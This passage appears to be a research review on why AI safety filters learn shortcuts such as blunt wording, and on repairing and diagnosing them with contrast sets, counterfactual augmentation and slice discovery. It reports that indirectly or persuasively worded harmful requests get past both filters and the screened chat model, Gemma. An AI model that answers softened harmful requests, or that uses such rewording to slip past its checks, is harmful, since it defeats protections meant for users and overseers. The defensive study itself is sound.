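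Some of the flips may be correct, because some paraphrases may have changed the meaning. One small language model, Qwen 1.5 4B, both wrote the paraphrases and judged whether they kept the meaning. On sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity, 64% of the pairs it accepted were close in meaning by the researchers' standard. Accepting only its most confident judgements raised this to 92% but left out more than 90% of the true matches. In one example, "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access", and Llama Guard's safety score went from 0.21 to 0.90. The second sentence allows authorised people in, so the meaning changed.

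Their experiments also show why a low flip rate is not enough. Training a filter to give every paraphrase its group's average score sharply reduced flips, but it also pushed scores towards "safe" and lowered accuracy on a separate benchmark by about a point. Some filters no longer rated any of the responses as confidently unsafe, so they would fail on a contrast set that includes both safe and unsafe responses.

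### Placebos and repeated calls

Editing a text always changes more than intended, and some models give different verdicts on the same text. Demirkiran and Ernstberger controlled for both problems when they edited 64 steps taken by AI agents, half of them safe. The first edit reworded the marker around untrusted text, as described earlier. The second replaced each tool's name with a meaningless code but kept its description. A placebo changed only spaces and line breaks in the data format. They sent each version, including the original and one with both edits, to Claude Haiku 4.5 three times, in a mixed order so that any drift in the service would affect all versions alike.

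The effect of an edit is the average change in the probability of blocking:

Δ = (1/n) · Σᵢ [ Pr(block edited stepᵢ) − Pr(block original stepᵢ) ]

| Edit | Change in blocking, Haiku | After subtracting the placebo | Change in blocking, GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker reworded | −8.3 points | −6.8 points | 0.0 points |
| Tool names replaced | +11.5 points | +13.0 points | +1.0 point |
| Placebo | −1.6 points | | |

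Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the edits changed only how many safe steps it blocked. Its accuracy rose from 73% to 82% with the first edit and fell to 62% with the second. Neither Luna nor TS-Guard, an open filter for agents' actions, showed effects this large. TS-Guard changed its verdict on 3 of the 64 steps when the marker changed. A cue that misleads one filter may therefore not affect another, so a developer has to test the systems in use.

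The Haiku result rests on few cases. Rewording the marker changed the blocking rate for six steps, and replacing tool names changed it for eleven. These changes also don't prove that Haiku used a shortcut, because a meaningless tool name may be a legitimate reason for caution, and nobody outside the project checked that the edited steps still deserved the same verdict.

Repeated calls also improve joint scoring. If the filter misses item i in a share mᵢ of calls and the model answers it in a share aᵢ, the expected rate of joint misses is the average of mᵢ · aᵢ over the harmful items, provided that chance variation in one system does not affect the other. Multiplying the overall averages of mᵢ and aᵢ would ignore whether the two systems tend to fail on the same items, which is what the test is meant to find.

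### Limits and possible remedies

The most serious limit is that someone must think of the right edit. To test a cue by changing it, an editor must already suspect it. A minimal edit that changes the label requires less foresight, because it leaves all the other features in place, including those that nobody has noticed. But an editor who starts only from blunt harmful requests will produce blunt harmless ones and never a mild harmful one. Editors should therefore start from both labels and work separately, so that one person's assumptions do not shape the whole set. Interviews like those for HateCheck bring in people who know how harmful text looks in practice. Even so, a contrast set can only prove that a weakness exists, because a classifier that passes may have others that these edits did not find.

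A contrast set can remove one cue and leave another in place. *Unimodal Shortcuts and Joint Scene-Intent Dependence in Vision-Language Safety Representations* (2026) paired each of 198 photographs with a harmless and a harmful question, so probes trained on the photographs alone scored 0.5, no better than chance. But a probe that received the question with a blank grey image reached an AUC of 0.96, against 0.94 for one that received the question and its photograph. Text alone gave 0.98 even on the 133 pairs without any of 80 words associated with danger, so phrasing still predicted the label. A simple check on a new set is to train a word-count classifier on part of it and test whether it can predict the labels of the rest.

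An edit can also change the correct label by accident, or fail to change it. To catch these errors, people need to judge every version without knowing which label the editor intended. For HateCheck, five annotators judged each case. The researchers dropped every case on which fewer than four agreed with the intended label, along with all cases from the same templates, 173 in total. *SameFact* (2026) contains 300 pairs of agent actions, and the two actions in each pair differ in one fact that makes the action safe or unsafe. All the pairs passed automatic checks, but when two people examined 120 of them, both approved only 105 on every criterion. A filter's errors on the other 15 may therefore come from flaws in the pairs.

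When a language model writes a contrast set, it will not include as harmful examples any harmful requests it mistakes for harmless ones, and a filter trained on labels from a related model may miss the same requests. Kholkar and Ahuja acknowledge that GPT-4o may have had an advantage on their benchmark because it wrote the prompts. Using people and models from several developers as editors reduces this risk, and comparing joint misses by editor shows whether one editor finds cases the others overlook. Models from different companies also share many mistakes, so at least some of the editors should be people.

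Finally, developers may end up training on a fixed set, either deliberately or because public examples get into a corpus. Shire and Kim's results show how completely this can restore a filter's score without fixing the filter. Developers can keep part of each set private and have new editors write fresh versions at regular intervals. If a filter does well on the old sets and badly on the new ones, it has probably learned the old editors' style. The screened model needs the same protection, because a model trained on the sets will refuse their harmful items, and the joint misses will no longer be counted.

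## Counterfactually augmented training data

Developers can use edited examples for training as well as testing. Counterfactually augmented data include the original training examples and minimally edited copies of them, each copy with its new correct label. Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, proposed this method to make classifiers rely less on words that merely correlate with a label.

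Researchers paid crowd workers to rewrite negative film reviews as positive and positive ones as negative. The new reviews had to be coherent, with no unnecessary changes. One worker turned "one of the worst ever scenes in a sports movie" into one of the wildest, and raised the rating from 3 stars to 8. In pilot studies an edit took about five minutes, and the researchers paid 65 cents for each. They rejected about 2% of the edits and kept 1,707 pairs for training and 488 for testing.

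### How edited pairs cancel a cue

Suppose a corpus has 1,000 negative and 1,000 positive reviews, and the word "horror" occurs in 100 of the negative ones and 20 of the positive ones. A classifier can use the word as weak evidence of a bad review. Editors then rewrite every review to reverse its sentiment, but leave "horror" in place because it has no bearing on whether the reviewer liked the film. This adds 100 positive and 20 negative reviews containing the word. In the combined data, it occurs in 120 reviews of each kind, so it no longer helps predict the label. In general, if a cue occurs in a share p of one class and q of another class of the same size, and the editors never change it, its share in both classes becomes (p + q)/2.

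Editors change only what makes the label true and leave the rest of the text alone, so they do not need to know which cue they are cancelling. In a safety corpus where harmful requests are blunt and harmless ones are mild, editing only the intent would add the missing blunt harmless requests and mild harmful ones.

Edited pairs are usually a small part of a corpus, so they weaken a cue's correlation with the label without eliminating it. Kaushik and colleagues added their 1,707 edited reviews to 19,000 ordinary ones. Accuracy on edited test reviews increased from 60.9% to 76.2% for one simple word-based classifier but only from 42.8% to 48.4% for another. BERT, which was pretrained on much more text, rose from 88.3% to 93.9%.

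### Results on sentiment and inference

The fairest comparison is between equal amounts of data. Kaushik and colleagues trained BERT on about 3,400 reviews, either all ordinary or half ordinary and half edited:

| Test reviews | Ordinary training data | Half edited |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, held out | 90.2% | 88.5% |
| Film reviews, edited | 86.1% | 95.1% |
| Amazon | 80.0% | 85.1% |
| Twitter | 79.3% | 82.9% |
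| Yelp | 85.3% | 89.4% |

Training on the edits lowered scores on the ordinary held-out test. On the three outside sources, it raised scores in 14 of 15 comparisons across five types of classifier.

The second task was inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. In the standard dataset, the second sentence alone is often enough to predict the answer. A network that received only that sentence scored 60.2% after training on 8,300 ordinary pairs, compared with 34.7% for always giving the most common answer. After training on the same number of pairs, some of them edited, it scored 44.0%, so the edits had removed much of the cue. BERT did much better on edited test pairs after training on edited ones. Both results come from data that the same project collected, so they don't show that a classifier would do better on inference examples from elsewhere.

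### Edits that cover too little

In *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data* (2020), Huang, Liu and Bowman trained RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on Kaushik's 8,300 inference examples and, separately, on 8,300 ordinary ones. The two versions did about equally well on a second inference dataset with text from ten other sources. Adding the edits to the 1,700 original examples helped, but so did adding ordinary examples. Huang and colleagues point out that if an edit takes a worker as long as a new example, there is no obvious reason to pay for edits. The edited data were also less varied, with about 70% as many distinct two-, three- and four-word sequences.

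On test examples that ended in a harmless phrase containing the word "not", the model trained on edited data did worse even than the one trained on the 1,700 originals. The researchers suspect that the edits strengthened an existing link between negation words and contradiction.

Joshi and He (2021), in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*, explain how this can happen. The arithmetic that cancels "horror" also cancels any genuine feature that editors leave unchanged. Suppose the university help desk from the earlier example also forbids students to stop any program during an exam. If editors always flip the label by changing who owns the program, the word "exam" will occur equally often under both labels in the edited pairs, and the filter will learn to ignore it. Joshi and He prove that, for a linear model, incomplete edits can produce a worse classifier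 than no edits when the edited features carry too small a share of the genuine signal.

They then sorted the inference edits by type and trained RoBERTa on 1,400 examples of one type at a time. After training on pairs in which the editor only inserted words, it scored 79.3% on new pairs of that type, compared with 74.9% after ordinary training. The same model did worse than the ordinarily trained one on other types of edit, scoring 67.8% against 75.2% on pairs with a replaced word and 55.0% against 69.3% on pairs with a changed negation. Training on more types of edit, with the number of examples fixed, raised accuracy on the second dataset, but adding more edits of the same types didn't help. The edited data beat ordinary data only below about 2,000 examples, probably because additional ordinary examples kept adding variety while additional edits repeated the same few changes.

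This objection is weaker when the corpus cannot correct the shortcut. In the inference datasets, ordinary examples already contained exceptions to the shortcuts, so adding more of them helped. If nearly every harmful request in a safety corpus is blunt, more requests from the same source will also be mostly blunt, and only edits or a new source can add less blunt ones. Joshi and He's result still limits what a developer can expect from edits that vary in only one way.

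### Hate speech and sexism

In *How Does Counterfactually Augmented Data Impact Models for Social Computing Constructs?*, Sen, Samory and colleagues (2021) tested the method on tasks close to safety filtering. They replaced part of the training data with edited examples and kept the total size constant. The table gives BERT's F1, averaged over the two classes.

| Task | Held-out test, ordinary data | Held-out test, with edits | Other source, ordinary data | Other source, with edits |
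|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.89 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.85 |
| Sexism | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.66 |
| Hate speech | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The held-out test wrongly ranks the repaired classifier below the unrepaired one on all three tasks, so a developer who chose by that score would reject the repaired version.

A year later, in *Counterfactually Augmented Data and Unintended Bias* (Sen, Samory and colleagues, 2022), the group tested the classifiers on posts from another source that mention gender or other identities. Training with edits cut the share of sexist posts that BERT missed from 64% to 33%, but raised false positives from 16% to 37%. For hate speech, misses fell from 44% to 24% and false positives rose from 36% to 43%. Some of this change may just be the classifiers flagging more posts overall.

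The edits may be another reason. The sexism data had edits in only one direction, from sexist to harmless, and 79% of the edits changed a gender word. Removing the gender word from a sexist tweet and labelling the result harmless makes the remaining gender words look even more like signs of sexism. Classifiers trained on a mixture of edit types had fewer false positives than those trained only on edits to identity words, and their F1 was no lower.

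### Edits written by language models

Human edits are slow and expensive, so researchers have tried to automate them. *People Make Better Edits* (Sen, Assenmacher and colleagues, 2023) compared edits by people with edits by ChatGPT and two weaker models. Classifiers trained on human edits did best on hate speech from other sources, and those trained on ChatGPT's edits came close. When two of the researchers checked 100 of ChatGPT's edits for each task, 14% of the sexism edits and 42% of the hate speech edits had failed to change the correct label. Such edits add hateful texts labelled harmless, or the reverse, to the training data. Newer models surely fail less often, but a model that misjudges a kind of text will also mislabel its own edits of it.

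Other work tries to make the edits more varied or better targeted. *NeuroCounterfactuals* (Howard, Singer and colleagues, 2022) lets a model make more than minimal edits, and in some settings a sentiment classifier trained on the results beat one trained on human edits. *SALAD* (2025) identifies the classes of words that a classifier's accuracy depends on and tells a language model to change only those.

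*TWGuard* (2026) applies the idea to a safety filter for Taiwan. It started from 882 safe texts and used a language model without safety training to write three unsafe variants of each. People then checked every variant and kept only those that met the definition of unsafe. Starting from safe texts is sensible because the harmful variants are then likely to keep some of the mild wording that harmful examples usually lack.

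*HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) does the same on a far larger scale. Its developers at Astroware AI divided harm into narrow subcategories and had a language model write each harmful prompt together with a harmless one that has the same subject and vocabulary but a different intent. For arson, the harmless prompts include questions about how investigators detect accelerants. Of the corpus's 1.26 million prompts, 35% are harmful and 48% are harmless but close to the boundary. The smaller of the two filters has 0.8 billion parameters and averaged an F1 of 90.9 on seven public benchmarks, outperforming open filters with up to 27 billion parameters.

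That score can't be credited to the pairs alone, because the training data also included translations, disguised attacks and ordinary harmless prompts. The generator also imitated the style of real prompts, some of them from the training portions of public benchmarks, which may make the seven tests easier. A high F1 on public benchmarks is also weak evidence about softly worded requests, which were almost absent from the three benchmarks that Karne examined.

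### Karne's fine-tuning experiment

Karne's harmful requests in three wordings allow a more direct test. These edits keep the label and change the cue, the reverse of Kaushik's. If a developer makes them for both harmful and harmless requests, every wording appears under both labels, as it does with Kaushik's edits.

Karne used 450 of the 647 harmful requests for training and kept 197 for testing, so that no wording of a test request appeared in training. Karne trained each version of the filter, Qwen3Guard, on equal numbers of harmful and harmless texts, repeating some where necessary, and reset its threshold to flag 1% of ordinary prompts. The results are averages over three training runs. The first column of figures gives recall on the 105 indirect test requests that Gemma answers. The next two give false-positive rates on harmless prompts reworded indirectly and on XSTest's harmless questions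 with alarming words. The last two give recall on harmful requests that use persuasion and on all 24 outside collections, which include the persuasive ones.

| Added training data | Answered requests | Indirect harmless | Alarming words | Persuasion | All outside tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 8% | 44% |
| Harmful requests, original wording | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% | 12% | 46% |
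| The same, plus hard negatives | 4% | 0.0% | 9.6% | 0% | 33% |
| Harmful requests, all three wordings | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% | 58% | 64% |
| Harmful and harmless, all three wordings | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% | 36% | 55% |
| The same, plus hard negatives | 91% | about 2% | 8.3% | 4% | 44% |
| Harmful and harmless, all three wordings, with two additions described below | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% | 23% | 52% |

Training the filter on the original wordings helped a little. Training it on all three wordings of the harmful requests nearly eliminated the misses, but it then flagged 16% of harmless prompts in indirect wording because it had seen such wording almost only in harmful texts. When Karne also rewrote the harmless training prompts in all three wordings, these false alarms fell to 1.1% and recall stayed at 89%. This version let through about 5 of the 88 test requests that Gemma refuses in blunt wording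 but answers in a softer one, compared with about 69 for the unmodified filter.

Lowering the original filter's threshold could not have achieved this, because the filter caught only 68% of the answered requests even when it flagged 10% of ordinary prompts. The approach also worked on Llama Guard 3. Training on harmful requests in all wordings raised its recall from 5% to 99%, but it then flagged 38% of indirect harmless text. Training on both harmful and harmless examples raised recall to 91%, with false alarms on 1.3% of that text.

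### Why hard negatives made things worse

Developers commonly add hard negatives, harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, to stop a filter from flagging too much. Karne used 1,350 of them from OR-Bench, a public test of excessive refusals. Adding them to the original wordings reduced recall on answered requests to 4%, and the filter caught none of the requests that used persuasion.

OR-Bench prompts mention sensitive subjects indirectly, and all of them are labeled "safe". The original harmful requests are nearly all direct. In the combined data, directness therefore separated harmful texts on sensitive subjects from harmless ones almost perfectly, and the filter learned that indirect requests are safe.

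Karne concludes that a style becomes a shortcut if it occurs under only one label. When only harmful texts were indirect, the filter learned to treat indirectness as a sign of harm, and when only harmless texts were indirect, it learned the reverse. When alarming words appeared only in harmful texts, it learned to treat those words as a sign of harm, which is why false alarms on XSTest rose from 0.4% to 13.7% after training on the original wordings.

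Filters can also learn the style of the dataset that supplies the harmless prompts. In an early version, Karne took these prompts from OpenAssistant but set the threshold on prompts from WildChat, a different collection of conversations. Every filter then needed a threshold above 0.99, and the one trained on original wordings did worse than the untouched filter. The filters had probably learned to associate OpenAssistant's style with safety and scored ordinary WildChat prompts too high.

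In the sixth row of the table, the filter with hard negatives did slightly better than the one without on reworded requests held out from Karne's data, 91% against 89%. But its recall on persuasive requests was 4%, against 36% for the filter without hard negatives. A developer who tested only on the held-out requests would have picked the worse filter, because those requests went through the same rewriting process as the training requests.

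### The costs that remain

The filter trained on both sides still flagged 9.4% of harmless questions with alarming words. To bring this down, Karne made two additions. The first was 450 harmless requests containing such words, in all three wordings. The second was a penalty for changing the filter's opinion of harmless text:

loss = −log p(correct verdict) + w · Σₖ sₖ (log sₖ − log tₖ)

The second term applies only to harmless texts. Here s₁, s₂ and s₃ are the new filter's probabilities for its three verdicts (safe, unsafe and controversial), t₁, t₂ and t₃ are the untouched filter's, and w sets the strength of the penalty. The term is zero when the two filters agree. Together the additions cut false alarms on alarming words to 4.8%, still twelve times the untouched filter's rate. They also lowered recall on persuasive requests from 36% to 23%.

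Adding more harmless requests with alarming words to the training data did not help, and using them as the only harmless examples was worse. Without ordinary harmless prompts in training, the filter gave 7% to 11% of ordinary prompts a score close to the maximum, so the threshold had to rise to 0.9995 and recall on answered requests fell to 40%.

The side effect was worse on Llama Guard 3. Its false alarm rate on alarming words rose from 1.6% to 29.6% after training on both sides, and the two additions lowered it only to 13.3%.

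### Repair and diagnosis

Training on edited data can both reveal and weaken a filter's reliance on a cue. If a filter had ignored directness, training it on texts that balance directness should hardly change its verdicts. Qwen3Guard's verdicts on indirect requests changed a great deal. The control, a version trained on the original wordings, shows that 18 points of the gain come from practice on requests of this kind. The further rise to at least 89% suggests that the filter had relied on wording.

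The inference is uncertain for two reasons. The control filter trained on 450 different harmful texts, each repeated three times, while the other filters trained on 1,350 different ones, so variety may account for part of the difference. A language model also wrote nearly all the indirect versions, and the filter trained only on harmful ones may have learned that model's style along with their indirectness. Kaushik and colleagues found that BERT could tell edited film reviews from ordinary ones 77% of the time, so edits can leave detectable traces. Karne's steering experiment, which shifted Qwen3Guard's activations without changing the text, avoids these problems and supports the same conclusion.

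Counterfactual augmentation can repair a filter's reliance on a cue that someone has identified. Karne suspected directness, varied it in both harmful and harmless requests, and removed most of its effect on the filter. Recall of 36% on persuasive requests is much better than 8% but far below the 89% on Karne's own rewrites, and the new false alarms show that fine-tuning can introduce one cue while removing another. Edits like Kaushik's can in principle cancel cues that nobody has noticed if the editors vary everything that makes a request harmful, but Joshi and He's results suggest that editors rarely do.

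The repair also leaves the screened model unchanged. Gemma still answers the indirect requests, and the filter is now the only layer that stops most of them. This is an improvement, but Gemma remains vulnerable if the filter is switched off or an attacker finds wording that the filter misses.

### Giving both systems the same edits

A next step is to train the screened model on the same augmented data to teach it to ignore how bluntly a request is worded. This could reduce joint misses, since the model would refuse more of the indirect requests that the filter lets through. It could also create a new shared shortcut. This is an inference from the results above, because Karne fine-tuned only filters and none of these studies gave the same edits to both a filter and a chat model.

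Hard negatives, which are harmless prompts that look risky, are the clearest danger. Developers add them to both a filter's training data and a model's safety training to reduce needless refusals. If both systems learned from Karne's combination of blunt harmful requests and indirect harmless ones, the filter would learn to pass indirect requests and the model might learn to answer them. Each system would score better on a test of excessive refusals, but more harmful requests would get past both. A random held-out part of the augmented data would contain the same combination, so it would not reveal the problem.

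If one language model writes all the edits, both systems inherit its blind spots, even if the edits are balanced. For example, neither system would train on softly worded versions of the requests that Opus refused to rewrite for Karne. A developer can lower this risk by having different people or models write the edits for each system, and by keeping a third set, from another source, out of both systems' training data. The examples in that set that both systems get wrong would show whether they had picked up a new shared weakness.

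## Automated slice discovery

People who write contrast sets or edited training data usually start with an idea of which cue to vary. Slice discovery can supply such ideas by automatically searching for groups of inputs on which a model does worse than its average, without a list of suspected cues. But the search relies on errors, and a shortcut that a filter shares with the screened model may cause none on a random test split.

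A slice is a group of examples with a common attribute. For example, some models trained to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays relied on chest drains, the tubes that doctors insert to treat the condition, and so often missed collapsed lungs in patients without drains. Those patients form a slice. The data that accompany X-rays may not mention drains, so researchers can't always find this slice by sorting the records.

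### The formal problem

In the version of the problem that Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025) set out in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, the search starts from a trained model f and a labelled validation set. Let S be 1 for examples in a group and 0 for all others. The group is an error slice if

E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | S = 1] > E[ℓ(f(X), Y)] + ε

where ℓ is the loss and ε is a margin that the user chooses. The group must also be coherent, meaning that a person can recognise what its members have in common. Without this condition the problem would be trivial, because the set of all the model's errors has the highest possible error rate but explains nothing. The search uses validation data because neural networks often fit their training data almost perfectly, which leaves few errors there to group.

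*Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022) defines the problem in nearly the same way and makes an assumption very important for safety filters, that the training, validation and test data all come from the same distribution.

### Domino

Domino is both the paper's title and the name of its method, which has three steps.

1. **Embed.** A network trained on pairs of images and captions turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content. The same network also embeds text, so a picture of a snowy street and the phrase "snowy street" get similar numbers.
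2. **Slice.** Domino fits a mixture model, which treats the data as coming from several overlapping clusters. It chooses the clusters that maximise

   Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(j) · P(zᵢ | j) · P(yᵢ | j)^γ · P(ŷᵢ | j)^γ

   where j is a cluster, zᵢ is the embedding of example i, yᵢ is its correct label and ŷᵢ is the model's prediction. If γ is 0, the clusters depend on content alone. A larger γ favours clusters whose members share the same kind of error, such as false positives.
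3. **Describe.** Domino averages the embeddings in a cluster and subtracts the average for the cluster's most common class. From a list of thousands of phrases, it then picks the one whose embedding best matches the remainder.

To test Domino, Eyuboglu and colleagues built 1,235 cases from photographs, medical images and recordings of brain activity. Each case had a dataset, a model and at least one slice on which the model was known to do badly. The weakness came from a rare subclass, a cue that correlated with the label, or wrong labels concentrated in one subclass. Domino identified 36% of the slices, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods, and gave the exact name of the slice in 35% of cases. These tests date from 2022 and did not include text, so they are weak evidence of how often a current tool would find a weakness in a safety classifier.

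When the weakness came from a correlated cue, a naive method that only sorts examples by label and prediction did better than Domino's mixture model. This is probably because a model relying on a strong cue makes most of its errors where that cue misleads, so sorting by type of error already isolates those cases. In the 10,000-prompt example, all 100 harmful requests that filter A misses are mildly worded, so the list of its misses is already the slice, though someone still has to notice what those requests have in common.

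### Manifold compactness

Domino encourages coherence only indirectly, through clustering. Yu and colleagues measure it and make it part of the goal. They link each example to its k nearest neighbours by embedding and define the manifold compactness of a group S as

MC(S) = (1/|S|) · Σ qᵢⱼ, summed over all i and j in S

where qᵢⱼ is 1 if j is one of i's nearest neighbours and 0 otherwise. This is the average number of links from one member to other members. With k = 10, a group that contains all of its members' neighbours scores 10, while 50 examples picked at random from 5,000 score about 0.1.

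Their algorithm, MCSD, gives every example a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1 and maximises

Σᵢ wᵢ · lᵢ + λ · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢ · wⱼ · qᵢⱼ

where lᵢ is the model's loss on example i and λ sets the importance of coherence. A limit on the total weight keeps the slice small. On 886 of the Domino benchmark's cases, the researchers measured how many of the ten examples each method ranked highest really belonged to the known slice:

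| Cause of the weakness | Domino | MCSD |
|---|---|---|
| Cue correlated with the label | 36.2% | 47.4% |
| Rare subclass | 52.5% | 61.1% |
| Wrong labels | 51.7% | 60.6% |

Slices caused by a correlated cue were the hardest for both methods.

Yu and colleagues also examined a BERT filter trained to detect toxic comments. It recognised 61.2% of toxic comments overall but only 25.2% of those in the slice that MCSD returned. In Domino's worst slice, it recognised 56.1%. The researchers gave ChatGPT ten comments from MCSD's slice and ten from the toxic comments as a whole and asked for the main difference. ChatGPT described the slice as detailed historical and ethical discussions that defended marginalised groups. After reading the comments themselves, the researchers concluded that the filter tends to treat a positive attitude towards minorities as a sign that a comment is harmless. Ten comments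 from each group are weak evidence. Some comments in the slice may also be mislabelled, and MCSD cannot distinguish wrong labels from the filter's errors.

### Describing slices in words

For text, a language model can describe each slice. *DISCERN* (Menon and Srivastava, 2024) clusters validation examples by meaning and keeps the clusters with above-average error. One language model proposes a description of each cluster, and another checks which examples fit it. The first model revises the description, up to five times, until it fits more than 80% of the examples inside the cluster and fewer than 20% of those outside.

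Training on 1,000 new examples written from these descriptions raised a small classifier's accuracy on a news classification task from 75.8% to 83.4%. Training on examples that imitated the clusters without any description raised it only to 80.7%. People were also over 25% better, in relative terms, at recognising new cases of a weakness when given a description instead of sample texts.

Other recent tools start from concepts. *CB-SLICE* (2026) explains errors using concepts supplied in advance, so "indirect wording" could appear in an explanation only if it were already on the list. The paper leaves incomplete lists to future work. *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini, 2026) extracts concepts from the classifier's activations. Its tool shows the texts that activate each concept and the classifier's errors on those texts.

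### Do slices lead people to correct beliefs?

Before acting on a slice, a developer has to draw a conclusion from it about the model. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues tested how often such conclusions are right in *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (2023). They trained an image model to recognise everyday objects and generated 60 groups of pictures that it tended to get wrong. Domino produced 20 of the groups, a similar algorithm called PlaneSpot produced another 20, and the remaining 20 were random samples of the model's errors.

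Fifteen computer science students each looked at 12 groups, 20 pictures at a time, and described in words where the model did badly. The researchers then collected new pictures that matched each description. A description counted as correct if the model's accuracy on those pictures was at least 20 points below its accuracy on the object in general. They found enough pictures to check 136 of the 180 descriptions.

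| Source of the pictures | Correct descriptions |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
| Domino | 73% |

Only the difference between Domino and random errors was statistically significant. Even with Domino, more than a quarter of the descriptions were wrong.

Descriptions of coherent slices were no more likely to be correct. Those that fitted at least 15 of the 20 pictures were correct 60% of the time, compared with 61% for all descriptions of the two algorithms' slices. Johnson and colleagues suggest that this happens because the algorithms select errors, so a slice can consist of the failures from a group on which the model mostly succeeds. For example, if a help desk's filter misses eight forbidden questions that mention laptops but catches 200 others that do, a developer who reads only the eight may wrongly conclude that the filter is weak on laptops.

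Participants also interpreted the same slice differently. Three people described each slice, and their descriptions were all equivalent for only 25% of the two algorithms' slices and all different for 30%.

### Testing a stated suspicion

*What Is Wrong with My Model?* (Yang, Hong and colleagues, 2024) presents SemSlicer, which works in the opposite direction, starting from a user's suspicion. A user who suspects that the filter makes more mistakes on comments about Muslims gives the criterion "Muslim". A strong language model labels a few examples for a prompt, and a cheaper model applies the prompt to every text in the dataset. The resulting slice is meant to contain all matching texts, including those the filter handled correctly, which avoids the selection problem that Johnson and colleagues describe.

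Across 26 groups with known members, SemSlicer's F1 at recovering those members averaged 71.6% in the best automatic setting and 75.9% when a person helped write the prompt. That was accurate enough for its main purpose, finding groups on which a model performs poorly. The model's accuracy was significantly below average on seven of the 26 groups, and the automatic version identified all seven, with one false alarm. Searching 6,000 comments for one group cost about $1.70, compared with an estimated $432 for crowd workers.

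The automatic version was less accurate on small groups. Its average F1 was 56.8% on a collection of online comments where each group made up 0.5% to 2.9% of the data. Part of the shortfall came from errors in the reference labels, since the researchers judged that 24 of 40 supposed false positives did belong to the group. Mild harmful requests make up 1% of the 10,000-prompt example, so a search for them would face the same difficulty.

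The criterion also has to treat harmful and harmless texts separately. In the example, filter A misclassifies 100 of the 5,000 mildly worded prompts, or 2%, which is also its error rate on the whole test, so the slice "mild wording" does not stand out. Among harmful prompts alone, however, filter A misses every mildly worded one and no bluntly worded one.

### Why the search can come back empty

If a filter's verdict matches the label on every test example, its loss is zero in every group, so no group's loss exceeds the average. A better algorithm or embedding doesn't help, because there are no errors to group.

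A developer who distrusts the labels might instead look for groups of prompts on which the filter and the screened model disagree. *BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) does this kind of search for pairs of language models. It groups words in context by their embeddings and by the probability each model assigned to them, then keeps only groups where the two probabilities differ clearly. This works for comparing models, but it discards any text that both models handle equally badly.

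For a filter and the model it protects, those discarded cases are the dangerous ones. The two filters from the 10,000-prompt example would give such searches the following material:

| | Filter A (wording) | Filter B (intent) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts on which filter and model disagree | 0 | about 390 |
| Joint misses if labels follow intent | 100 | about 2 |
| Joint misses if labels follow wording | 0 | 0 |

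A search for prompts on which the filter and the model disagree would return hundreds for the filter that protects the model and none for the filter that adds no protection. With correct labels, a slice discovery method could group the 100 harmful prompts that both filter A and the model miss, because they share mild wording. If the labels follow wording, those misses are not counted as errors, so the method cannot group them.

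*UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) starts from unlabelled training texts rather than from errors. A language model reads the texts and proposes cues, each a small program that checks whether a text has a certain feature. Statistical tests keep the cues that predict a label. The next step checks whether the classifier overpredicts that label on texts that have the cue but a different correct label. Finally, a language model edits the cue out of some texts to measure how much the classifier's prediction changes. On a task of judging whether one sentence follows from another, this procedure confirmed nine of ten cues for BERT and six for RoBERTa.

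UNMASK would probably expose filter A if the labels were correct, because the test contains 100 blunt harmless prompts and filter A flags them all. It would fail if the labels followed wording, because no blunt prompt would then be labeled harmless. An optional setting could also hide the shortcut. It discards any cue that covers nearly all of a class, since such a cue may be part of the class's definition, and blunt wording covers 98% of the harmful prompts. A developer who suspects a perfect cue should turn that setting off and go straight to the edits, which don't require the corpus to contain exceptions to the cue.

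### Searching for joint misses in another pool

The remedy is to run the search on labelled requests from a different source, with joint misses as the error. Let J(x) be 1 if a harmful request x is a joint miss, and 0 otherwise. The search then looks for a coherent group S of harmful requests with

P(J = 1 | S = 1) > P(J = 1) + ε

where both probabilities refer to harmful requests only. MCSD can use J directly, because it accepts any loss. With repeated calls, the loss can instead be each request's expected rate of joint misses. This is an extrapolation, since the slice discovery studies above looked for one model's errors or for differences between two models.

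Such a search could find the indirect requests in Karne's data. About 252 of the 647 indirect requests (39%) got past both Qwen3Guard and Gemma, compared with about 277 of the 1,941 requests across all three wordings (14%). That margin of almost 25 points would qualify the indirect requests as an error slice. But the pool contains so many of them only because Karne already suspected that wording mattered and had them written. Of the 647 original requests, 14 were indirect, and at the same rate about five of those would get past both models. An algorithm would have little chance of recognising a pattern in five requests.

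Finding and labelling a suitable pool is the most expensive part. If one real request in 1,000 is harmful and 5% of the harmful ones get past both systems, people would have to label about 20,000 random requests to find each one that both systems missed. Abuse reports and requests written by outside testers should contain a much higher proportion of these misses. The labellers must judge intent, so a language model related to either system is a poor choice for the job.

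Once a few joint misses are known, software can help find more like them. In *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) train a small classifier to recognise a slice and repeatedly ask a person about the texts it is least sure of. On a dataset of toxic comments, 250 such answers, or 2% of the available labels, were enough to recognise one slice with 85.8% accuracy. Slices with characteristic words, such as comments about women or Christians, needed only a few hundred labels. For some vaguer slices, such as comments that readers found sad, the classifier barely improved with nearly 1,000. Indirect requests may resemble the vaguer slices, because they are united partly by the absence of certain words.

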